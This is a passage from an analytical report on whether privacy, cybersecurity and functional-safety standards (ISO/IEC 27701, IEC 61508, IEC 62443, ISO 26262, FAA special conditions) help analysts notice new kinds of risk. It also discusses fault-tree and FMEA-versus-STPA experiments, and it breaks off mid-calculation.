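| Encryption | Encrypts records in storage and in transit | Met | The analysts' software decrypts them for any query |
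| Logging | Records who opened which data and when | Met | The log does not show why they did so |
| Retention | Keeps secure copies for five years | Met | A longer history makes the predictions better |
| Purpose | Has written down "customer service and marketing" | Met | The phrase is wide enough to include the pregnancy score |
| Notice | Mentions "personalised offers" in its online privacy policy | Partly met | Customers would not guess that this includes pregnancy |

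Everything in the first three rows is true. In the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the objective of user access management is to allow authorised access and prevent unauthorised access. The objective of cryptography is to protect confidentiality, authenticity and integrity, and the objective of logging is to record events and produce evidence. The marketing analysts, like the dispatcher who looked up drivers' movements, did nothing that these controls forbid.

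The old controls are more misleading about retention, because those for backups and records exist to prevent loss. A manager trained in security will tend to see five years of safe copies as an achievement. Under the GDPR, the retailer would have to explain why it needs a named customer's shopping history for that long, and a 30-day refund policy would do little to justify it.

No row from the old system prompts the analyst to ask whether the company may use shopping records to work out who is pregnant. The purpose row, which comes from ISO/IEC 27701, should prompt that question, but only if the retailer describes its purposes precisely. The analyst would see that the pregnancy score is a new use of the data if the listed purpose were "awarding loyalty points", but not if it were "marketing", which is broad enough to include the score.

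The GDPR also requires a controller that wants to reuse data without relying on new consent or a specific law to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The controller considers the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences, and safeguards such as encryption. The retailer's security would count in its favour, but as one factor among several. The sensitivity of the data would count heavily against the retailer, because the GDPR restricts the use of health data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules for sensitive data also apply to information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly.

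Even a careful analyst could miss a risk because of timing. If the retailer did its gap analysis in March and the marketing team had its idea in September, the pregnancy score did not exist at the time of the analysis. A survey of the company's personal data would have listed shopping baskets and addresses. The best protection in this case is a privacy impact assessment, which a controller carries out before starting a risky new use of data. The European version of the standard sets out what the assessment must contain, including the purpose and legal basis, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and the risks to the people concerned. Where appropriate, the controller must also ask those people for their views. Somebody in marketing still has to recognise that a new set of coupons needs such an assessment.

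An analyst using NIST's approach would start with the retailer's action instead of the controls. The retailer infers something new about a customer from data she provided for another reason. She would not expect this, and the harm could range from embarrassment to violence at home. With LINDDUN, the analyst would probably reach the same concern through unawareness and through linking, because the loyalty card connects purchases that mean little separately. Non-repudiation would raise another problem that the six rows do not cover. Reliable purchase records protect the shop against false refund claims, but they also prevent a customer from denying that she bought a pregnancy test if a relative obtains her account history.

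Experiments are needed to show whether analysts who use these methods find more risks in practice. A company with no security system could also write "marketing" in the purpose row without thinking further. But the retailer's existing system adds a column of truthful "met" entries, which makes it easier to believe that the work is nearly finished.

### What a certificate proves

The retailer might eventually obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 27701 as well and offer it as evidence of GDPR compliance. Article 42 of the GDPR provides for certification, but of "processing operations", meaning particular uses of personal data. It also states that certification does not reduce the controller's responsibility for complying with the law.

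Under Article 43 of the GDPR, a certification body needs accreditation from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both. The national body must apply ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. Auditors of management systems usually work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021. As a result, an auditor of the retailer's management system checks that the retailer has a procedure for approving new uses of data and that staff follow it, while someone certifying a processing operation has to examine the loyalty scheme itself.

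In *Guidelines 1/2018 on certification and identifying certification criteria* (2019), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says assessors should look at the personal data, the technical systems, and the processes and procedures connected with the operation. A management system can supply evidence about the processes and procedures, but it cannot replace an assessment of the data and the technical systems.

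CNIL applied the distinction to ISO/IEC 27701 in 2020. It said the standard is not specific to the GDPR and is not, as such, a certification instrument under Article 42. But it also called the standard the state of the art in privacy protection, and wrote that adopting it would let organisations demonstrate an active approach. On this view, the retailer's certificate is worth having, but the retailer could not use it to answer a complaint about the pregnancy score.

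Businesses may not distinguish between certification to the ISO standard and certification under the GDPR. Lachaud (2020), in *ISO/IEC 27701*, predicted that ISO certification could dominate the market because it gives companies a ready-made way to handle security and data protection together. He warned that this could threaten GDPR certification by creating two competing approaches to compliance, but he also thought it might raise the general level of protection.

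The European version of the standard offers a way to combine them, with one assessment of the management system and another of the processing operations. The result still depends heavily on which operations the company submits. The retailer could submit only the part of its loyalty scheme that awards points, pass both assessments, and leave the marketing team's analysis out of scope. The European text requires the retailer to consider how its activities depend on one another when it sets the scope. An assessor would find the marketing team's work fairly quickly by following the purchase records from the till, but might not if they started from the retailer's own description of the scheme.

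## How cybersecurity was written into functional safety standards

ISO and IEC added privacy to an established security system. In factories, power stations and vehicles, security is the new subject, because engineers there had spent decades preventing accidents before anyone connected the machinery to a network. Their standards deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly. A deliberate attack can cause the same explosions and crashes as a broken part, so the existing system already dealt with the harm but not with this cause.

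### Hazards, risks and safety integrity levels

According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on the two main standards for industrial plants, ISO and IEC expect engineers to follow the same steps wherever safety is at stake. Engineers first identify the hazards, which are potential sources of harm such as an overheating chemical reactor. For each hazard, they estimate the risk, which combines the worst harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. If the risk is too high to accept, they redesign the plant or add a safety function.

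In the reactor, a safety function might consist of a temperature sensor, a controller and a valve that shuts off the supply of chemicals. Engineers call the equipment that performs such functions a safety instrumented system and keep it separate from the control system that runs the plant day to day.

Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how reliable it has to be. If the plant rarely needs the function, SIL 1 means it fails between one time in ten and one time in a hundred when called on. Each higher level is ten times stricter. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), better known as IEC 61508, sets the lowest failure rate for a single system at one in 100,000, which IEC regards as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve.

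Such figures suit parts that wear out, because engineers have records of how often those parts fail. They suit programming mistakes less well, and IEC accepts that engineers generally cannot calculate the probability of that kind of failure. Instead, it prescribes careful development methods and lets manufacturers who meet all the requirements claim to have reached the target.

The chapter describes three ways an intruder can upset this scheme. The intruder can create the hazard by letting too much of a chemical into the reactor. They can also overheat the reactor every day, which wears out the vessel and invalidates the engineers' estimate, because it assumed overheating would happen once a year. Finally, they can interfere with the sensors so that the safety function never acts. An engineer who lists only what can break would probably write down a faulty sensor and a stuck valve but miss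 a working sensor whose readings someone has altered.

### A recommendation and a requirement

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard, which committees have adapted for particular industries. The 2010 edition requires engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" when they analyse hazards, but it only recommends the steps that follow. Engineers who conclude that an attack is reasonably foreseeable "should" carry out a threat analysis, and those who find threats "should" analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. IEC standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements.

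IEC also excluded much from the scope of the 2010 edition, including precautions against unauthorised people who might damage a safety system, and requirements for security policies. The hardware part has no clause on security, and the software part has one, in an annex, about describing any security measures in the safety manual.

The order of these steps affects which risks people notice. A threat analysis starts only after the safety team decides that an attack is foreseeable, and a team with long experience of physical failures such as corroded pipes may decide that nobody could reach a controller with no outside connection. In 2010, the year the current edition was published, the Stuxnet malware was found in an Iranian nuclear facility that had no such connection. Someone probably carried it in on a USB stick.

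For process plants such as refineries, IEC adopted a stricter rule in the second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016. IEC (2026) still sells that edition, with a 2017 amendment, as the current one. Under the rule, an operator "shall" carry out a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, whether or not the safety team expects an attack. The assessment must describe the devices, threats, possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures taken. It must cover human error as well as attacks, and every phase from design to maintenance. The system's design must then withstand the risks identified in the assessment.

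A mandatory assessment can still miss risks. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* cites a 2015 investigation by the think tank Chatham House, which found that staff at nuclear plants charged their phones and tablets from USB ports in the control room. Malware on a phone could enter the plant through those ports. An assessor following IEC's clauses on access would check passwords and permissions at the engineering workstation, but might learn about the phones only by spending a night shift with the operators. The chapter also notes that IEC requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access.

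*Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, by Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, tests how a broader description of a system affects its hazard analysis. The researchers studied vehicles that carry material through an underground mine. An operator above ground can drive some of them over a network, which lets work resume after blasting while dust and gas still make the mine unsafe for people. The researchers first did a preliminary hazard analysis according to IEC 62061, a safety standard for machinery. They then expanded the system description to include malicious people and every interface that someone could tamper with, and repeated the analysis.

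The researchers found new hazards "quite easily" in the second round. They said the original analysis had missed these because "the root causes were not considered to be failures". This fits the theory that old categories keep people from noticing new risks, but the same researchers did both rounds, and they give no counts. In the second round, they could also draw on the first and on a list of prompts they had written themselves, and they never compared the results with a fresh analysis. If anything, the case shows that people can extend an old method successfully once somebody changes its definition of what can go wrong.

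### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC asked for comments on the general standard in 2017 and received more than 250. Some national committees objected that the standard dealt inadequately with cybersecurity. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist who belonged to both revision teams, described the resulting dispute on a public mailing list. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) sets out two incompatible proposals.

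Ladkin's proposal would have changed "should" to "shall" and required engineers to specify and meet security requirements for the vulnerabilities they found. The rival proposal would have removed every mention of cybersecurity, even from the hazard analysis. Its supporters compared cybersecurity with electrical safety, which has its own standards and which IEC 61508 does not cover.

The comparison between electrical safety and cybersecurity is weaker than it looks. A badly earthed controller may give someone a shock, but the engineers' other risk estimates still hold. An attack can make those estimates wrong, because it can change how often a hazard occurs and whether the safety function works.

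From December 2019, Ladkin took a smaller part in the revision because he was unhappy with how the teams had handled the issue. When IEC circulated a draft in 2022, he wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out".

The draft that IEC (2025) put to a vote still requires engineers to consider malevolent action during the hazard analysis, so the proposal to remove every mention of it did not prevail. IEC (2026) describes the scope of the final text similarly, saying that apart from the hazard and risk analysis, the series has no "normative requirements for malevolent action arising from a security risk". "Normative" means binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. IEC refers readers to other standards for security itself.

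The 2025 draft also contained a sentence calling it "essential that measures be taken" throughout the life of the system against any foreseeable cyber risk that an assessment had identified. The 2026 scope description omits this sentence. IEC may have dropped it or merely shortened the description.

Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's project record still listed the edition as in development mid-month. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

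Ladkin's complaint applies most clearly to software. In *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3* (2019), he noted that the standard's 2010 edition has more than 40 pages of requirements for safety software, none of which explicitly addresses vulnerabilities. A program could meet every requirement for SIL 3 and then fall below that level when someone exploited a flaw in it. Ladkin drafted about 15 pages of changes. One of the first two people to comment thought the document could be shorter, and the other thought it was pointless.

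Ladkin took one side in this dispute, and his opponents' reasons are known mostly through him because the committee's discussions are confidential. His opponents had noticed the risk of cyberattacks, since they argued about it for years. But an engineer who relies on the finished standard may never hear of that argument, and will see only the prompts that remain in the text.

### The case for a separate security standard

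The separate standard is IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. Under part 3-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), engineers divide a plant into zones and conduits, which are the connections between zones. They assess the risk to each zone and conduit, set a target security level and document the requirements. The levels run from 1, the most basic protection, to 4. Other parts are for plant owners and component suppliers.

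Specialists can revise such a series without reopening a safety standard. Hänninen and colleagues put the usual interval between editions of safety standards at ten years, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has lasted sixteen. Detailed security advice from 2010 would now be badly out of date. A plant also needs protection against theft and lost production, so it makes sense to run one security programme that covers these as well as safety. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial security, reports that the 2024 edition of the part for plant owners removes duplication with ISO/IEC 27001, which many owners already use.

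In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, Ladkin (2019) replied to Andrew Banks, who could understand why IEC did not want "yet another security standard" and preferred a text that told engineers to consider security but went no deeper. Ladkin agreed that IEC 61508 should not explain how to do a security analysis, provided that it specified when engineers should consider security and what they should record. He had less sympathy for large companies that wanted safety and security kept apart because their own safety and security departments were separate.

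When two standards share the work, some risks may be covered by neither. To prevent this, IEC published a technical report, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually called IEC TR 63069, which gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central idea is a "security environment", in which all the relevant protections are in place and effective. Under this guidance, safety engineers should evaluate their safety functions assuming that those protections work.

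This gives each team a manageable job. The safety engineer can calculate how often a valve will stick without guessing what a foreign intelligence service might do. But the assumption is only as good as the security team's list of threats, and Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, objected that the report never suggests checking that list for completeness. In a reply with the same title, Martyn Thomas (2019), another contributor to the mailing list, wrote that he thought everyone would want such an environment, but that the definition did not help anyone build one or prove they had it.

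The same assumption can appear further down the chain. The OPC Foundation, an industry group, publishes a specification for exchanging safety data between machines. The group leaves security out of its compliance tests because it assumes the underlying mechanisms are already secure enough. It does require a threat analysis of the complete installation, but if the people doing that analysis assume a certified component has already been tested for security, nobody will test it.

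The two teams' requirements can also conflict. A security specialist may want the control-room screen to lock after three wrong passwords, while a safety engineer wants a frightened operator to be able to stop the reactor at once. In a second message titled *IEC TR 63069* (2019), Ladkin asked which standard required anyone to compare such demands and resolve conflicts between them. The published report has a section on trade-offs, but only as guidance. As with the self-locking shop door, an analyst in either team could tick off the password rule without seeing how it affects the other team's work.

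IEC 62443 also fits some industries better than others. Ladkin quoted a rail specialist who could not put fences and patrols around trackside equipment. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes one response, a European rail specification that adapts IEC 62443 and builds security into the existing safety process. For machinery, European committees are drafting a standard, prEN 50742, on protecting safety data and control functions from corruption. According to *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), the draft addresses the effect of cyber threats on functional safety, which the EU's general law on the security of digital products does not explicitly cover. These documents address the connection between safety and security, so a gap analysis based on them would at least include it.

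### What the usual calculation leaves out

Safety engineers often use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough protection. They multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each layer fails. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose the pump that cools a reactor fails once every ten years. An alarm then sounds in the control room, but the operators do not respond one time in ten. The last layer of protection is a safety function that shuts off the supply of chemicals. Dangerous undetected failures, which disable this function without anyone noticing until the next test, occur at a rate λ of 2×10⁻⁷ per hour. The plant tests the function once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours.

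Just after a test, the function almost certainly works. Just before the next one, the probability that it has failed is about λT, or 0.0018. The average over the year is half of that:

λT/2 = (2×10⁻⁷ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 8.8×10⁻⁴

The function therefore fails about once in every 1,140 times that the plant needs it, which is within the range for SIL 3. The expected accident rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 8.8×10⁻⁴ ≈ 8.8×10⁻⁶ a year

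or one accident in roughly 114,000 years. If the company tolerates one in 100,000 years, the design passes.

Now suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year that someone breaks into the plant's network, stops the pump, silences the alarm and disables the safety function. Because the attack defeats all the layers at once, its probability can't be reduced by multiplying together the chances of each layer failing separately. The attack is about 114 times as likely as the accident whose probability the engineers calculated. A safety function ten times as reliable would reduce the total risk by less than 1 per cent.

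Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) treats independence as a fair assumption for physical faults, because industry gives the control and safety systems separate sensors, valves and power supplies. But many plants connect the two systems to exchange data, and an attacker who controls one may be able to reach the other through that connection.

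Tantawy and colleagues rewrote the method to include attacks. A simplified version for the reactor shows how security limits what reliability can achieve. If a is the yearly rate of attacks that defeat everything, the highest acceptable failure probability for the safety function is

(10⁻⁵ − a) / 0.01

| Successful attacks per million years | Highest acceptable failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
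| 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 or more | No safety function is reliable enough |

The value of *a* is hard to estimate. Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data on attacks comparable with equipment failure records. For a laboratory reactor in Qatar, they made their own estimates from penetration tests and a public vulnerability database. They put the chance of a successful direct attack on the control system at about 3 per cent, and the chance of reaching it from a compromised safety system at 28 per cent. On those figures, an attacker who has compromised the safety system is about nine times as likely to reach the control system as one who attacks it directly. They offer the numbers only as an illustration, and attackers change their methods when defences improve.

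The invented rate of one in a thousand may therefore be far too high or too low. But leaving attacks out sets a to zero, which is also a guess. In this example, an attack more likely than once in 114,000 years would outweigh everything the engineers calculated. The IEC already deals with programming mistakes by prescribing methods rather than a probability, and it could treat attacks the same way. The security levels in IEC 62443 are a step in that direction.

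The yearly test of a safety function should reveal a burnt-out relay, but it could miss malware that doesn't interfere with the function until the attacker wants it to fail. The signed test record would then be accurate but provide little evidence of how well the plant is protected against attack.

Safety engineers' knowledge can help defend against cyberattacks. For example, they could add a spring-loaded relief valve to the reactor, which an attacker on the network could not switch off. If the valve failed one time in a hundred, the rate of both kinds of accident would fall by a factor of 100. A security specialist might never think of a mechanical valve as a defence against hackers. This supports Cohen and Levinthal's view that existing knowledge helps people deal with a new subject, although it helps here only if someone has listed the attack as a risk.

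However, companies do not always act on the risks they recognise. Ladkin recalled hearing a senior safety engineer at a very large company insist that nothing effective could be done about Triton, malware designed to attack safety instrumented systems. If the company left its plants exposed for that reason, it had noticed the risk and accepted it.

### Three standards for one car

Carmakers have separate standards for three causes of harm. ISO 26262, which adapts functional safety to the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers malfunctions. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cyberattacks. ISO 21448 covers harm from causes that include the limits of a system's performance and foreseeable misuse by the driver. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety and security terms in Chinese, describes this as harm that can arise "even without system failure".

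The table applies the three standards to a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians but, on one occasion, does not.

| Standard | Cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunction | A chip in the camera failed |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attack | Someone sent false messages over the car's internal network |
| ISO 21448 | Limited performance | The camera worked as designed, but could not pick out the pedestrian against a low sun |

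The pedestrian suffers the same injury in each case, so an analyst who starts from the harm could easily think one entry in the register is enough. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component can fail, would lead the analyst directly to the chip. It would lead to the low sun only if the analyst counted a camera that met its specification as having failed.

Hänninen and colleagues examined an edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and found no mention of security, although researchers had by then taken remote control of a Jeep's brakes and steering through its entertainment system. A carmaker could have fully met that edition without considering such an attack. Attacks are much harder to overlook in a gap analysis when they have a separate standard.

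Dividing the work by cause can leave some risks without an owner, though. Suppose a prankster puts a sticker on a speed-limit sign and a car's camera misreads the sign. Nobody has broken into the car and no part has failed. The security team may consider this a camera weakness, while the camera team considers it an attack. The risk will be recorded only if one of the teams takes it on, or if someone else starts from the car driving too fast and works back to every possible cause.

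### Special conditions for aircraft

US aviation law handles new risks differently. When the existing rules lack adequate safety standards for a novel or unusual feature of an aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues "special conditions" for that design. These add whatever the FAA considers necessary to match the level of safety that the existing rules provide, as Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, explains.

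The FAA has used this power repeatedly for aircraft whose electronic systems connect to outside networks. PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* summarises an example that took effect in June 2026. Honeywell had to identify and assess security threats to the jet's electronic systems and protect those systems from unauthorised outside access, including during maintenance.

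In a hurried gap analysis, an engineer might match the jet's new internet connection to existing rules on electronic equipment, mark those rules as met, and look no further. Under the special-conditions rule, the engineer and the regulator must instead ask what is new about the design and whether the existing rules are adequate for it, so a partial match leads them to investigate further.

The rule has limits as a model for other organisations. Somebody still has to recognise that a feature is novel, and a new way of attacking an old radio might not trigger the rule, because it applies to features of a design. The rule also depends on a regulator that can refuse to approve the aircraft, and a company that extends its own management system usually has nobody with that power.

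Writing special conditions for each design is also slow. In *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the FAA proposed permanent cybersecurity rules for large aircraft, engines and propellers. It expected them to save time and money while keeping "the same level of safety" as the special conditions. Manufacturers would have to assess the risks from unauthorised electronic interference and plan how to control them, according to *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024), a summary by the law firm Jones Day. By the beginning of June 2026, the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office for review. Once the rules are in force, network attacks will have their own category, and the FAA can reserve special conditions for features that its rules do not yet cover.

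## Experiments on whether categories change what people find

The headings in a standard affect which risks people notice only if people rely on those headings when looking for risks. Psychologists tested this in the 1970s with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Later researchers compared whole methods of hazard analysis, which give analysts different questions to work through.

### A car that will not start

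In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. The event was a car failing to start and delaying a trip by at least a minute. The tree had six branches for particular kinds of problem and one labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused.

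Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw it without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 26 saw it without those for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Cars still fail for the reasons left out of the tree, so students who saw a shortened version should have added those failures to "all other problems".

| Branch | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
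|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" if students had allowed for the missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who did not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" by 39 points, but they raised it by about 6 and assigned the rest to the battery, fuel system and engine. Students who did not see the battery, fuel and engine branches should have raised it by 53 points, but raised it by about 15.

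The instructions had warned everyone that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so such a disclaimer does not solve the problem. In a second study, people with a shortened tree also judged failures to start less likely overall. If the same happens with risk registers, missing headings will hide particular risks and also make the company look safer.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen of them saw the full tree, and 16 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The mechanics with the shortened tree gave "all other problems" 21.5 points, but the answers from the full-tree group implied it should have received 44.1. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students.

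That slightly understates how well the mechanics did. They moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved 16 per cent. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but its direction fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that related knowledge helps people notice things. But the mechanics' estimates still left out more than half of the missing share, so that help can be limited.

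People who saw only the name of a branch attributed about as many failures to it as people who saw everything listed beneath it. But when the researchers presented the same set of problems as two branches instead of one, people thought those problems caused about 30 per cent more failures.

The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had a single control for privacy, and the 2019 extension added dozens of privacy headings. If people treat controls as they treated branches, longer guidance under the single control would have done little to make privacy seem more important, and the extra headings would have done more.

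The experiment has two limits. First, the students divided up 100 failures rather than searching for causes, so a student who gave too little to "all other problems" might still have thought of the ignition if asked to write a list. Second, the benchmark was the opinion of the people who saw the full tree, not repair records. Naming a cause makes it easier to imagine, so the full tree may have led people to overestimate some branches. Slovic and colleagues make the same point about an engineer who tries to reassure an audience by listing improbable ways nuclear waste could escape from a salt bed. The audience may leave more worried because they had not realised so much could go wrong.

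### Why the missing branches disappear

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With no ignition branch to remind them, people think of fewer ignition problems. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A student who thinks of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter may count it under the battery if no branch for the starting system is visible. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and so expect "all other problems" to be small.

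The researchers told participants cover stories of varying credibility. They also observed people listing causes, which isolates availability, or how easily a cause comes to mind. In another task, people sorted causes into categories, which shows how much they disagree about where a cause belongs.

Availability was the main cause of the effect, and Russo and Kolzow call it a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity added to the effect where the designers of a tree could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree believable.

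The three explanations call for different remedies. If people trusted the list too much, a manager could tell them to trust it less. If they cannot think of the missing causes, the manager has to give them something that prompts new ideas, such as another list, a colleague from a different department or a walk around the site. If the categories are ambiguous, the manager has to define them more clearly. This ambiguity resembles the problem of partial counterparts, since an analyst who files "secure teleworking" under privacy has put a cause in the closest category shown.

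The result on credibility may not fully apply to companies. A laboratory cover story has less authority than an international standard backed by audits and certification, and an employee who questions the standard's list may also create more work for colleagues.

If people overlook risks that have no heading, adding headings should help them notice some of those risks. Alex Albert, Matthew Hallowell and colleagues tested this by teaching construction crews to go through sources of energy, such as gravity, motion, electricity, pressure and chemicals, when discussing the work ahead. The crews named more hazards afterwards. Workers tend to notice without help that something could fall or hit them, so the prompts are most useful for less obvious sources such as pressure. It probably helped that the list came from a theory of how injuries happen rather than from the company's own accident records.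 But the list leaves out risks that don't involve a source of energy, such as a supervisor bullying an apprentice.

### Two ways to analyse a train door

Engineers rarely search for hazards using only a list of headings. They use methods that give them questions to work through in order, and two of these methods differ in a way that matters for unfamiliar risks.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts with unacceptable losses, such as the death of a passenger. The two methods can be compared on a small system, the automatic door of a train. It has a controller, a motor, the door itself, and a sensor that reports the door's position. The controller also receives signals about the train's position and any emergency.

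An analyst using FMEA lists these parts and writes down how each could fail, why, and what would follow. The sensor might report an open door as closed, so the train leaves with the door open. The motor might jam and trap passengers. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

With STPA, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives commands and receives feedback. For each command, they consider several ways it could be unsafe and then work out how each could happen. The table shows this analysis for the command to open the door.

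| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Passengers cannot escape from a fire while the train is stopped in a tunnel |
| The controller gives it at the wrong place | The door opens on the side away from the platform |
| The controller gives it too early | The door opens before the train has stopped |
| The controller ends it too soon | The door stops half open, and a wheelchair user cannot get out |

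The tunnel fire shows the difference between the methods best. If the designers programmed the controller to keep the door shut unless the train is at a platform, the door would stay shut during the fire even though the position signal, motor and controller were all working correctly. An analyst using FMEA would have no obvious component failure to identify, whereas one using STPA would consider when it is dangerous for the door to stay shut, and may well think of a fire.

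The analyst still has to think of it, though. STPA also depends on the list of losses and the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the laptop that maintenance staff plug into the controller, nobody will examine the commands the laptop can send. Someone who draws the diagram from an old equipment list could carry the old system's omissions into the new method.

### Twenty-one students and three systems

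In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students, most of them master's students, into three groups of seven. The students knew something about the software in machines but had little experience of safety analysis.

Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system. The systems were a train door like the one above, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the most complex of the three, the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. Before each task, the students trained in the method for two hours. They then had two hours to write safety requirements for the software (statements of what it must or must not do) and agree on a joint list.

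| Average for each method | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences between the methods' results were statistically significant. STPA took significantly longer than FMEA and fault trees, which took about the same time. The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to understand and use did not differ significantly, but they rated STPA as more applicable to the task than FMEA.

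Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row of figures "recall", which usually means the share found of everything there was to find, but their total included only what the groups reported. The three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent, as they would if the researchers counted a requirement again each time a different method produced it. If they had counted shared requirements once, the figures would add up to more than 100 per cent unless the lists had nothing in common, which seems unlikely for three analyses of the same train door.

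The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists. Groups using STPA wrote about a third more requirements than groups using FMEA and took about a quarter longer. The second row is a better indication of whether a method broadens people's search, because it counts types such as a missing input, a wrong output or missing feedback. STPA led FMEA by only seven percentage points on that measure.

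These percentages come from nine group reports, three for each method. The design was sensible because it balanced the groups and systems, and the students did not know what the researchers expected. But the students had no older analysis to start from, and the researchers did not sort the requirements by whether they had a counterpart in one.

### One braking system, analysed twice

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, looked more closely at what each method produced. They studied a system that warns a driver of an imminent crash and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. Another, who had not seen the results, then analysed it with FMEA from the same documents. Both took as long as they needed.

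STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21. The researchers matched the two lists and counted 30 distinct hazards. They report that 13 were found by both methods, but their row-by-row comparison shows 11, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA hazards. Using the count of 11, STPA missed 8 of the 30 hazards and FMEA missed 11.

The researchers also sorted the hazards by type and published the results as percentages, which the table converts to counts. Some hazards belong to more than one type, so the columns add up to more than their totals.

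| Type of hazard | STPA only (11) | FMEA only (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Failure of a component | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| System as a whole | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods produced similar results, although STPA gave a more detailed account of the causes. This gives little support to its supporters' claim that STPA is better than traditional methods at finding hazards that involve software, people and interactions between components. Neither analyst recorded any human errors. The researchers suggest that this is because the system involves too little human input, but a driver can ignore the warning or press the wrong pedal.

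Some individual hazards are more informative than the totals. Only the STPA list included three cases in which a false signal makes the car brake with nothing in front of it. An analyst who asks what happens if a command comes too early will reach that hazard quickly. The FMEA analyst had mostly listed ways a function could fail or give a wrong result.

On the other hand, only the FMEA list included an attacker who impersonates one of the car's sensors. This is surprising because FMEA was designed for parts that break, but the analyst had added a row for "trust boundaries", the points where a system must accept or reject the data it receives. An old method can evidently cover a new kind of cause if someone adds a row for it.

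The scoring then pushed the attack to the bottom of the table. The analyst gave it the maximum of 5 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection, and

5 × 1 × 3 = 15

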